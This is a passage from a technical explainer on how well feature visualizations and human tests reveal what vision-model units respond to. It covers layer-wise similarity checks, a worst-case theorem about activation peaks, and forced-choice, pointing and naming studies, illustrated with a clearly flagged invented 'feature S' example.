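where $n$ is the number of activations and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of activation $i$. The value is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The team then rescaled the results so that the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1:

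$$\text{normalised similarity} = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here is an invented layer with five units, two photographs of siskins, and a visualization of the bird model's "siskin" output.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siskin photograph A | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Siskin photograph B | 6 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
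| Visualization | 18 | 31 | 4 | 26 | 9 |

The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for photograph A and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 for photograph B. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, which is the ceiling. The visualization's ranks are 3, 1, 5, 2, 4. Against either photograph, the squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 0.3$. If siskins and other species correlate at 0.2 in this layer, the normalised similarity is (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.17. The worst mismatch is unit 4, which responds weakly to both siskin photographs but is second strongest on the visualization. The visualization's activations are also several times larger, but this doesn't affect $\rho$, which depends only on their order.

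For the real experiment, Geirhos and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes at random, made ten visualizations of each using Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and discarded photographs that Inception-V1 misclassified. The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest with 802,816 activations. They estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years, so they computed a sample of the comparisons.

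The normalized similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, activations for cat photographs were about as different from those for cat visualizations as from those for flowers, airplanes or pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third. Two other measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, gave the same pattern.

The mismatch in the earliest layers isn't very worrying, because those layers respond to edges and colours, and the team accepts that a useful visualization might differ from photographs in such details. The mismatch in the middle layers is a bigger problem. Olah and colleagues had described units there as responding to parts of objects and to complex concepts, which a picture of a cat ought to share with photographs of cats. The rise in agreement at the end offers limited reassurance, because the optimisation pushed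 one output unit as high as it could and the last layers feed that unit almost directly. Some agreement there is expected even if earlier layers processed the picture differently from photographs.

Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the visualizations' low scores in most layers. The team recomputed the ceiling and the floor with two other sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newer collection on which standard models are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If unfamiliarity were the cause, two NINCO photographs of the same kind of object would also produce dissimilar activations, which would lower the ceiling and raise the visualizations' scores relative to it. But the photographs stayed well above the visualizations in all but the last few layers.

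This control covers unfamiliar photographs but no other unfamiliar kinds of picture. People recognise a pencil drawing of a cat at once, yet it might score just as low in the middle layers. If it did, a low score would indicate that a picture isn't a photograph, rather than that it isn't a cat. Drawings or paintings of the ten classes would be a useful further comparison.

The measure also has weaknesses. It counts every activation in a layer equally, including the many that hardly affect the class in question. The rescaled value is unstable in layers where the ceiling and the floor nearly coincide, and Geirhos and colleagues dropped only the layers where the gap was below 0.01. The result comes from one network and one way of making pictures, and they acknowledge that other networks might behave differently. The result is good evidence against assuming that the 2017 pictures of Inception-V1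 show how it processes ordinary images, and a reason to run the check on newer models and methods.

### How much a peak reveals about the rest

Suppose the optimisation worked perfectly and returned the image that activates a unit most. Geirhos and colleagues treat the unit as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an activation, and they say a viewer understands $f$ only if the viewer can predict $f(x)$ for a new image. They consider three versions of this task, from hardest to easiest: predicting the activation exactly, predicting it to within some error, and predicting only whether it is closer to the unit's maximum or its minimum. Besides the image with the highest activation, the viewer also gets the image with the lowest activation and both values.

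A viewer who guesses the midpoint between a unit's lowest and highest activations will never be wrong by more than half the range. If the activation runs from 2 to 10, a guess of 6 is off by at most 4.

The team proved that, for a black box, no rule for turning the pictures into predictions can guarantee an error of less than half the range. For any such rule and any unit, another unit has exactly the same pictures, and the rule's prediction for it is off by at least that much on some image.

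The proof is easy to follow if an "image" is a single number between 0 and 1. Say that the visualizations put a unit's minimum, 0, at $x = 0.2$ and its maximum, 1, at $x = 0.8$. One unit that fits stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$, climbs to 1 at $x = 0.8$, and stays there. Another starts climbing at $x = 0.2$, is already at 1 by $x = 0.5$, and stays there. Both are compatible with the same two pictures, but at $x = 0.5$ the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 for both, and any other guess is wrong by more for one of them. Nor can the viewer say whether the activation at that point is closer to the maximum or the minimum. (The flat stretches make the sums easy. Tilting them slightly would give each unit a single peak and hardly change the gap.)

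For feature S, such a pair could be one unit that responds only to stripes on a belly and another that responds to stripes anywhere, with both responding most strongly to the same picture.

It might seem that knowing more about the unit would rule such pairs out. Mostly it doesn't, as the team's results show ("no" means that there is no guarantee, not that every guess fails):

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can they predict its activation, exactly or closely? | Can they predict whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
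|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| Its activation only ever rises, or only ever falls, as the inputs rise | No | No |
| It is convex (curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs plus a constant | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes |
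| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The second row follows from the example above. Both units consist of straight segments, and a large enough ReLU network can reproduce any such function exactly, so knowing that the model is a neural network rules out neither of them. Knowing that the network was trained doesn't help either, since each function is the best fit to some set of training data.

The weighted sum is more surprising, because it is about the simplest thing a unit can compute. Take an image of two pixels, with 0 for black and 1 for white. One unit computes $x_1$, the brightness of the first pixel, and another computes $1 - x_2$, the darkness of the second. An image with a white first pixel and a black second pixel gives both units their maximum of 1, and the reverse gives both their minimum of 0. On an image with two white pixels, the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. So an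 image that maximizes a unit's output doesn't show which of its parts the output depends on.

This ambiguity is easy to reduce in practice. An optimization that starts from grey pixels would leave the second pixel grey for the first unit, because changing that pixel doesn't affect the unit's output. Geirhos and colleagues note that a penalty term can make weighted sums predictable in the same way. Nobody has a comparable remedy for the curved functions inside deep networks.

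The theorem concerns the worst case, as the team acknowledges. It shows that misleading twins exist for almost any unit, but not that training often produces them. The team points out that its counterexamples are very simple functions, which training could easily learn, but finding out how often it does would require solving large open problems in learning theory. In experiments, viewers do predict activations from visualizations better than chance. This is compatible with the theorem because a viewer's habits of interpretation may happen to suit the units in one test, though the viewer can't know in advance whether they will suit those in the next.

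Some evidence suggests that the activations of real units do vary a lot around their peaks. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tests twelve output units of a ResNet50 that had been trained to resist small misleading changes to its input. For each unit, the researchers started from ten photographs that activate it strongly. They generated some images that stayed fairly close to a photograph but silenced the unit, and others that differed greatly from it but activated the unit just as strongly. Robust training is supposed to limit how fast activations change, so these units should have varied less than those of an ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues also manipulated the visualizations of a robust ResNet50, which lowered its accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points.

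If a peak is informative because the unit's behavior is simple, units that behave more like linear functions should be easier for people to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1 for which earlier work had measured how well people predict activations. Starting from each unit's top photographs, they followed the gradient to increase the activation further and measured how sharply the gradient turned from one step to the next. Units whose gradients turned less in the first few steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and human score. But the team identified this early pattern only after looking at many path lengths, and a second measure of straightness, covering the whole path, showed no relation to human scores (0.02). The team calls the evidence preliminary, which seems right.

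The theory also applies to top-activating images. Two units can share the five or ten photographs that activate them most and differ on the next one, so it was worth sampling S's photographs from all four bands of activation.

### Replies and later methods

In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah and colleagues, who are proponents of the method, wrote that by itself it would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding" and presented it as one building block among several. They also warned that even genuine examples can mislead by showing only one "facet" of a feature. Part of the disagreement is therefore about emphasis. But they also argued that optimisation "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations", and the layer-by-layer result counts against this claim. Optimisation finds something that causes a high activation in the optimised picture, but a photograph may cause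 one by other means.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues criticize feature visualization, but their conference poster still recommends it for exploring a network and generating hypotheses, though not for confirming them. In their paper, they say that researchers should always combine it with examples from a data set, and that anyone who proposes a new visualization method should test it with the layer-by-layer check.

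Some newer methods try to make synthetic pictures that the network processes more like photographs. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from a real photograph instead of noise and strengthens whatever in it activates the feature. The paper reports verifying that the network processes the results along "a natural circuit". This is the right kind of test, but starting from a photograph makes it easier to pass because most of the photograph remains. A stricter test would look only at how the activations changed, and check whether they moved in the direction that leads from photographs with weak responses to those with strong ones.

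*VITAL*, which matches the distribution of activations to that of real images, does very well on tests at the end of the network. When Görgün and colleagues generated pictures from ResNet50, the network assigned the intended class to 99.9% of those made with *VITAL*, 29% of those made with MACO and 21% of those made with the 2017 method. MACO had done far better in its developers' tests on other networks, so these figures depend a good deal on the set-up. Görgün's team also plotted activations from the second-to-last layer for five dog breeds. *VITAL*'s pictures fell in the middle of the clusters formed by real photographs, while the 2017 method's all fell on one point far from any cluster.

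This does not amount to passing the check. Accuracy and the cluster plot concern the last layers, where even the 2017 pictures had begun to resemble photographs. *VITAL* also copies statistics from real images at a few chosen layers, so agreement at those layers is partly a result of the copying. A fair check would use layers whose statistics the method did not copy.

A synthetic picture can match photographs in the model's late layers and still be close to useless to a viewer. In the same experiments, DeepInversion, an older method that also uses activation statistics, produced pictures that ResNet50 classified correctly 100% of the time and that fell into the right dog clusters. But people found it hard to see a dog in them, and CLIP, a separate model that matches images to captions, recognised only 30% of DeepInversion's ResNet50 pictures, compared with 67% of *VITAL*'s.

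In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example using current image encoders. They started with a blank white image and a target, such as the average output of DINOv3 for photographs of one dog breed. They changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time and kept the change if the model's output moved closer to the target. After 50,000 attempts, about 0.6% of the values had changed and the image looked like a white page with a few coloured dots. Among 1,000 possible targets, the intended one was the best match 86% of the time, and the median similarity to the target (0.64) was slightly higher than for real photographs (0.61). With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the intended target was the best match 94% of the time.

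When Gupta and colleagues gradually blended such a dotted image into a real photograph of the target, the similarity often dropped sharply partway through and recovered only near the photograph. They conclude that the model processes the dots and the photograph differently, even though it produces the same output for both. The drop alone doesn't prove this, because blending also fades the dots and lays them over detail they weren't optimised for. They also tracked only the final output, not the layers in between. The dotted images still show that an image can match a photograph in the last layer while having almost nothing else in common with it.

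Researchers who use feature visualization have become more careful about how they describe it. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts human brain activity. One optimised image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. The authors caution that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), a study of models that classify tissue samples, advises against reading such pictures as faithful reconstructions of how the model decides.

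### Applying the check to feature S

The original check relies on class labels, which S doesn't have, so the researcher needs substitutes. The 14 photographs in the top band, with activations from 9 to 12, can supply the ceiling. The floor should come from bird photographs on which S is inactive. If it came from photographs of cars and kitchens, a visualization could score well just by looking like a bird. Only the layers before S matter, because the check is about how the network computes S's activation.

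In an invented example, the visualization of S shows fine parallel stripes on a pale, rounded shape, and its normalised similarity is 0.1 in the early layers, 0.2 in the middle ones and 0.7 just before S. The picture fails the check, so the researcher can't use it as evidence that the network detects striped bellies in photographs by their fine parallel stripes. The description "stripes, most strongly on bellies" still holds because it is based on the sampled photographs. The picture can also still be a source of ideas. If its stripes are unusually fine, the researcher can make the stripes in real siskin photographs finer or coarser and measure S each time.

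The picture may have failed the comparison only because it leaves out other things the 14 photographs share, such as feathers, branches and blurred backgrounds. A picture with only stripes will lack the activations that go with them, even if it shows exactly what S responds to. Weighting each activation by how much it contributes to S, as *VITAL* does when it builds its pictures, would make the comparison fairer.

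Geirhos and colleagues describe their check as necessary but not sufficient. They give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic picture of cows on grass would pass easily, and the viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Ordinary top-activating photographs pass by definition and can mislead in the same way. For S, a lifelike siskin on a streambank could pass at every layer even if S responded only to the streambank. The researcher can treat a picture that passes roughly as one more strongly activating photograph, and still has to find out which part of it S responds to, for example by painting out the stripes and then the bank.

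## Testing viewers with a choice between two images

Comparing activations layer by layer shows whether the network processes a picture of feature S like a photograph of a striped bird, but not what a person learns from the picture. To find out, researchers show people some pictures of a feature and ask them to predict its response to images they haven't seen. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the usual version, in which the viewer chooses between two images. For several years researchers compared models by their scores on this test. Then a control experiment in 2026 showed that viewers can get part of the score without understanding the feature.

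### How a trial works

The test uses the same layout that Colin and Goetschalckx's team used to compare units with dictionary directions. Nine reference images that strongly activate the feature appear on the right, and nine that weakly activate it appear on the left. In the middle are two new photographs, one from each end of the feature's range. The viewer chooses which one also strongly activates the feature and rates their confidence from 1 to 3.

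Viewers only have to choose which middle image goes better with the references on the right, so people who have never heard of activations can take part. Bethge Lab's summary of the study, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualizations*, explains that this is a question about similarity. A viewer can therefore answer correctly by noticing any resemblance, whether or not the feature responds to it.

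*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the largest study using this test, ranked ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs by how strongly they activated each unit, then built 20 trials per unit. The top 180 photographs became references, and the next 20, still within the top 0.02%, became correct answers. To make the references equally strong in every trial, the researchers split the 180 into nine groups by rank (1 to 20, 21 to 40 and so on) and gave each trial one photograph from each group. They chose the weakly activating images in the same way from the bottom of the ranking.

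### Photographs and feature visualizations as references

Borowski's team tested units of Inception-V1, defining a unit's activation as a channel's average activation over the image. In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 92% of trials when the references were photographs and in 82% when they were feature visualizations made with the 2017 method. Without references, they were close to chance. When they chose correctly, they were also more confident with photographs than with visualizations and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. The team had included photographs only as a simple baseline and hadn't expected them to help more than the visualizations.

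A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of references:

| References | Photographs | Feature visualizations |
|---|---|---|
| One strong | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |

Participants who knew convolutional networks well did no better than laypeople, which encouraged researchers to recruit viewers online in later studies. Participants were only slightly more accurate on units hand-picked for their clear visualizations than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. With nine strong and nine weak visualizations as references, accuracy was 82% in the first experiment and 72% in the second, a gap wider than either margin of error (about 4 points). Accuracy in a study of this size probably depends a good deal on which people and units it includes.

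Photographs have an advantage as references when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to understand how units behave on natural images. Supporters of feature visualization say it shows more precisely what a unit is sensitive to, which should help with photographs as well. But when the references resemble the test images, viewers can also choose correctly while misunderstanding what the unit responds to. In an example from Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, a unit responds to feathers, but a viewer could correctly pick the image of a bird while believing that the unit responds to beaks or greenery.

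### Covering part of an image

A viewer who knows which part of an image activates a unit should be able to predict the effect of covering that part. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, again on Inception-V1. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and covered part of it with a plain square of 90 by 90 pixels, about a sixth of a standard input image. Of all possible positions, they used the two that left the unit's activation highest and lowest. The viewer saw nine strongly activating reference images and chose which of the two covered versions activates the unit more. If the unit responds to dogs' eyes, the correct choice is the version where the eyes are still visible.

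The team recruited 323 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed answers from 50 people in each of five groups. One group saw no references and scored 60%. The group that saw feature visualizations scored 68% according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its main text. The other three groups saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, or photographs blurred except in one important patch. They scored 66% to 67%. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

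A score of 68% is only 8 points above the 60% people get without seeing any pictures of the unit, so it shows less understanding than a comparison with the 50% expected from guessing would suggest. People can reach 60% without the pictures because some parts of a photograph matter to most units and others, such as blue sky, matter to few. Always choosing the version that leaves more of the main object visible would score 63%, as would always choosing the version whose covered area had less contrast.

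The blurred photographs nearly gave away which part of the image mattered, yet they didn't help more than the other pictures. Two of the researchers who designed the task also took the test, and they scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd. Either none of these pictures conveys what the units respond to, or the task gives a good explanation little chance to help, perhaps because the square rarely covers exactly what a unit responds to. Viewers tended to score higher when the two versions differed more in activation, which gives some support to the second possibility. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visualizations have no special advantage than that viewers learn almost nothing from them.

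In 2023, Klein and Brendel looked for an upper bound on what visualizations convey. Their participants had to match five sets of natural images to feature visualizations. Guessing would get one set in five right on average, so luck helps less than in a choice between two images. The paper's title states their conclusion: *Feature Visualizations do not sufficiently explain hidden units of Artificial Neural Networks*.

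### Nine models and harder test images

These experiments gave researchers some reason to hope that newer models would do better. A larger model has more units and so less need for superposition, and models trained on more data make more humanlike decisions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel therefore ran the original test on nine models. The smallest was Inception-V1, with 6.8 million weights, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 convolutional network with 89 million. The others included vision transformers, models trained on 400 million captioned images instead of about a million ImageNet photographs, and a robust ResNet50.

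For each model, 63 people who passed the quality checks answered 40 trials each, which gave 30 answers for each of 84 randomly chosen units. The whole data set covers 767 units and contains more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the checks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, later compared an automatic score with human measurements of this kind.

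With photographs as references, viewers chose correctly around 80% of the time for all nine models. They did worse with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer trained on ImageNet than with Inception-V1, the oldest model, though most differences between models weren't significant. The models' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to how well viewers understood their units. Photographs helped viewers more than visualizations did for every model the team tested with both (they made no visualizations for the transformers).

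The 80% accuracy applies only to extreme images. For ResNet50 and a ResNet50 trained with captions, the team kept the references and made the test images less extreme. In the mildest version, the correct answer came from the 99th percentile of activations, so the unit still responded to it more strongly than to about 99% of the 1.28 million photographs. Even so, accuracy dropped steeply with photographs as references and fell close to chance with visualizations. With photographs as references, accuracy fell further when the correct answer came from the 95th and 85th percentiles, where the team didn't test visualizations. Units that scored well on the easy test didn't necessarily score better than others on the harder ones.

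Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder test was unfair. If a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to another further down, the reference images would not help viewers judge the test images. The researchers found that activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, and concluded that the harder images belong to the same kind of response. The smooth curve isn't conclusive evidence, since a unit that responds most strongly to dogs and slightly less to violins could produce one too. Either way, the viewer has learned about the top of the unit's range, not the unit as a whole.

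### Ruling out the wrong answer

Colin and colleagues repeated the test for ResNet50 and ViT-B/32, a vision transformer with patches 32 pixels wide, with one change. They kept the weak references on the left but replaced the strong references on the right with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates the unit. If viewers could succeed only by understanding what activates the unit, they should now score 50%.

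For both models, participants scored above the 50% expected from guessing. For ResNet50, 62 participants scored 60.0% over 2,480 trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants scored 53.6% over 1,840 trials (51.3% to 55.9%).

The weak references on the left help viewers rule out the wrong answer. Colin and Goetschalckx's team had tried to block this shortcut by using contrast images from similar categories. In an example from the 2026 paper, the weak references make it obvious that the unit is not a corn detector, even though it is hard to say what the strong references have in common.

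The first study contained hints of the problem. Three of Borowski's participants said the weak references had been important to their decisions, and the researchers were often surprised that people had found the right image. Their condition without references couldn't reveal the shortcut, because it removed the references that make the shortcut possible.

The shortcut may have inflated the advantage of photographs over visualizations, since nine photographs of corn are easier to recognise than nine synthetic images that a unit responds to weakly. It can't explain the whole advantage, because photographs were still 9 points ahead with a single strong reference and no weak ones. Losing the shortcut may also explain some of the drop on harder test images, where the wrong answer is less extreme and so probably resembles the weak references less.

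### Is subtracting the baseline the right correction?

Colin and colleagues give the 2023 scores as 83% for ResNet50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Subtracting the baselines leaves 23.0 points for ResNet50 (83 − 60.0) and 26.4 for ViT-B/32 (80 − 53.6), which reverses the ranking. They rightly conclude that raw scores from different models aren't comparable. But the subtraction doesn't show that people understand ViT-B/32's units better, because it relies on an assumption about how viewers combine the two sources of information.

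Suppose, as a simplification, that viewers either know the answer to a trial or guess at random. A score of 83% then means that they know 66% of the answers and guess the other 34%, getting half of those right. A baseline of 60% means that they can solve 20% of trials by elimination. For ViT-B/32, the corresponding figures are 60% known and 7.2% solvable by elimination.

How many trials can they solve by understanding the unit? That depends on the overlap. If they never understand the unit in a trial that they could also solve by elimination, the figure for ResNet50 is 66 − 20 = 46%. If they understand it in all of those trials, the figure is 66%. If the two are independent, the share $u$ that they solve by understanding satisfies

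$$(1 - u)(1 - 0.20) = 0.34$$

because they must guess whenever both fail. This gives $u = 57.5\%$.

| Assumption about trials that viewers can solve by elimination | Solved by understanding, ResNet50 | Solved by understanding, ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers never understand the unit in them | 46.0% | 52.8% |
| Viewers understand it as often as in other trials | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Viewers always understand it in them | 66.0% | 60.0% |

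Subtraction corresponds to the first row. Its 23.0 and 26.4 points are half of 46.0% and 52.8% because a coin toss would have got the other half right. The transformer leads in that row, the two models are practically tied in the second, and ResNet50 leads in the third. The corn example fits the first row, but a trial with clear references on both sides would fit the third. Average scores can't show which kind of trial is more common.

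Sampling error is another reason not to rely on the reversal. The corrected scores differ by 3.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3.7 points if every answer is treated as independent. The true margin is wider because answers from the same person or about the same unit tend to be alike. The researchers designed the 2023 study to detect a difference of 10 points between models, the smallest they considered relevant in practice.

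The baseline could also be too high or too low. When the right-hand images have nothing in common, viewers may rely on elimination more than they normally would. Or they may follow the instructions and choose whichever middle image happens to resemble something on the right, so the baseline would miss some of the images they could have ruled out.

The finding that scale doesn't help still holds for these two models to the extent that no correction gives either a large lead. Colin and colleagues didn't measure baselines for the other seven. For their own comparison of six models, they dropped the choice between two images and had viewers point to or describe the feature.

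### Running the test

The choice between two images is still a quick way to test whether pictures of a feature help people predict its response. A researcher who wants to use it should plan for four things:

- Baseline condition: a separate group of viewers does the same trials with uninformative images on the right, which measures elimination. Another group sees no references, which measures what people can guess from the test images alone. Fel and colleagues included a group without pictures when they tested MACO.
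- Catch trials: a few obvious trials identify people who aren't paying attention. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel mixed five into the 40 real ones and rejected anyone who failed more than one. They also rejected people who finished in under 135 seconds or chose the same position more than 90% of the time. In total they discarded 43% of the answers they collected. Such rules should be in place before the data come in, and the catch trials should use other features, because filtering people by their success on the tested feature would raise its score.
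- Hard distractors: the wrong answer should show the same kind of scene as the right one, so that ruling out a category doesn't help. The right answers should come from the feature's whole range and not only from the top.
- Number of trials: with $n$ independent answers, the standard error of a feature's score $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a score of 80%, 30 answers give 7 points and 100 give 4, so 30 are too few for a claim about a single feature.

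The researcher has to adapt the test for feature S. Its activation is zero on 9,380 of the 10,000 photographs, so there are no nine "weakest" images, and the researcher has to choose which of the 9,380 to use as left-hand references. This choice determines how much elimination can help viewers. The researcher picks photographs of plain-bellied finches and sparrows in the same surroundings as the striped birds, including some taken on the streambank, and takes the wrong answers from the same pool. Viewers who believe that S responds to birds or to streambanks will then find both middle images equally plausible in many trials.

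The references on the right are the nine images that activate S most strongly. The correct answers come either from the five photographs left in the top band or from the band with activations from 3 to 6. Each viewer gets one trial about S among trials about other features, so viewers can't use earlier trials to learn what S responds to. In each condition, 100 viewers answer. All the results are invented.

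| Activation of S on the correct answer | Top nine on the right | Uninformative images on the right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 90% | 55% |
| 3 to 6 | 66% | 55% |

The earlier sample of photographs helps interpret the 66%. In the band from 3 to 6, 6 of the 20 photographs showed striped bellies and 15 showed stripes of some kind. Viewers who had learned to look for striped bellies would recognise 30% of the correct answers and guess the rest, scoring about 65%. Viewers who had learned to look for any stripes would recognise 75% and score about 88%. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 9 points, so 66% is consistent with looking for striped bellies but not with looking for any stripes.

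Viewers apparently learned the narrower description from the top nine images. It works for the most extreme photographs but fails for most of the others. The researcher can replace those images with nine photographs drawn from all four bands and repeat the test with new viewers. A score near 88% would mean that people can understand S well enough and that the original nine had misled them.

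## Testing viewers by asking where a feature fires and what it shows

When viewers choose between two images, they can find the right one by ruling out the other. Colin and colleagues measured this shortcut in a control experiment and replaced the choice with two tests that don't allow it. In one, viewers see a single new photograph and click where they expect the feature to be. In the other, they describe the feature in a sentence.

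The team ran both tests on SAE features from the last layer of six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-B and the smaller ViT-S, were trained on photographs with category labels. The other four, all the same size as ViT-B, are foundation models, which are trained on very large collections without such labels and serve as a starting point for many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions.

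The team tested the three most important features for each of 559 photographs, so in every trial the feature had influenced the model's answer for that photograph. After removing people who failed the quality checks, the team analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants, of which 4,470 were descriptions and about 8,900 were clicks. There was slightly less than one click per combination of feature and photograph because the team chose to test many features once rather than a few repeatedly.

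### Scoring a click

The viewer studies a MACO picture of the feature, nine top-activating images and nine RISE heat maps, then clicks on the new photograph. The researchers score the click with a heat map of that photograph. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, a workshop paper that uses the same test, give the details. They blur the map a little, so that each value represents a small region, and find the share $p$ of pixels whose value is no higher than the one at the click. They do the same for the map's mean value, which gives $p_\mu$. The score is

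$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[6pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In an example with invented numbers, the mean of feature S's heat map lies at the 70th percentile. One viewer clicks on a siskin's belly, at a pixel in the 90th percentile, and scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20/0.30 ≈ 0.83. A second viewer clicks on the branch, at the 35th percentile, and scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25.

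The correction for the mean matters because heat maps differ in shape. On a highly concentrated map, a few high values might raise the mean to the 90th percentile, and the click that scored 0.83 would score only 0.5.

The researchers call 0.5 chance, but it is the score for a pixel of average importance, not the expected score of a random click. With the mean at the 70th percentile, a random click lands below it 70% of the time, scoring 0.25 on average, and above it 30% of the time, scoring 0.75 on average, so the expected score is 0.40. People rarely click at random, though. Many would choose the main object, and features that help a model name an object often fire on it, so a viewer who ignored the nine images might still score above 0.5. A researcher can measure this by showing a separate group only the new photograph.

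Asking where a feature fires is also ambiguous, because in a transformer the patch with the high activation can be far from whatever causes it. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, describe a CLIP feature they call "despair". Its highest activation was on a patch of bare floor, but spilled pills together with a frowning face caused it. They inspected 100 features per layer by hand and found such mismatches in about 14% of them at layer 22, the worst layer. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found DINOv2 features that are active everywhere except on a rabbit, yet stop firing when someone removes the rabbit.

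RISE maps show which parts of an image cause a feature to fire, so in the pointing test a click on the rabbit would count as correct. That seems like the right convention, but it works best for features with one cause in one place, because a single click can't cover both the pills and the face.

### Scoring a description

In the naming test, viewers see the same pictures, write one sentence about the feature, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Describing a feature in their own words is harder for viewers than judging a word someone else supplies. Görgün and colleagues included both tasks in a study with 58 participants, and they point out that a supplied word already reveals what the picture should show.

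Colin and colleagues score the sentences in two ways. The first, plausibility, uses CLIP to turn the description and a crop from a top-activating image into two lists of numbers, $t$ and $v$, and measures how closely their directions agree:

$$\cos(t, v) = \frac{t \cdot v}{\lVert t \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The crops are 96 pixels wide and centred on the feature's location, so scoring descriptions against them rewards viewers for being specific. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 against the full images. Against the crops, the longer description scored 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261. The second score, agreement, uses a language model to measure how similar different viewers' descriptions of a feature are.

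Neither score checks a description against images outside the top of the feature's range. For feature S, "striped belly" would probably fit the nine crops better than "stripes" does, and most viewers would write "striped belly". Plausibility and agreement would both be high, although only about 23% of the photographs that activate S show striped bellies.

A small survey by Chiaburu and colleagues suggests that people can name a feature correctly without being able to predict its activations accurately. Sixteen people described two SAE features and then predicted their activations on new images. Most correctly recognised "branches" and "water", but their predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of only 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, and individual results varied widely. The feature was inactive in six of the 20 test images. The seven people who recognised all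 or nearly all of these cases had written more detailed descriptions.

### Results for the six models

The table gives medians, with pointing scores multiplied by 100. The second pointing column gives scores for the same clicks measured against heat maps from HSIC, another method that hides parts of the image.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing, RISE | Pointing, HSIC | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
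| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.273 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.274 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.269 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.260 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.253 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.259 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B on both tests. ViT-B led the best of them by 6.3 points with RISE heat maps but by only 1.4 with HSIC maps, and ViT-S fell below DINOv3 and CLIP with HSIC. Some decline in scores is expected with HSIC because the viewers had learned from RISE maps, but there is no reason to consider RISE more correct.

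The models' plausibility scores span only 0.021, less than the gain from adding "bulging eyes" to "stingray". CLIP's grades might also be biased toward descriptions of its own features, so the team repeated the scoring with six other models that compare images with text. Among the five tested models of equal size, ViT-B came first and SigLIP last with all six graders, including SigLIP itself. CLIP's second place is less secure, because it fell to fourth when BLIP was the grader. The graders may all miss the same things, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that none of them can establish what a feature responds to.

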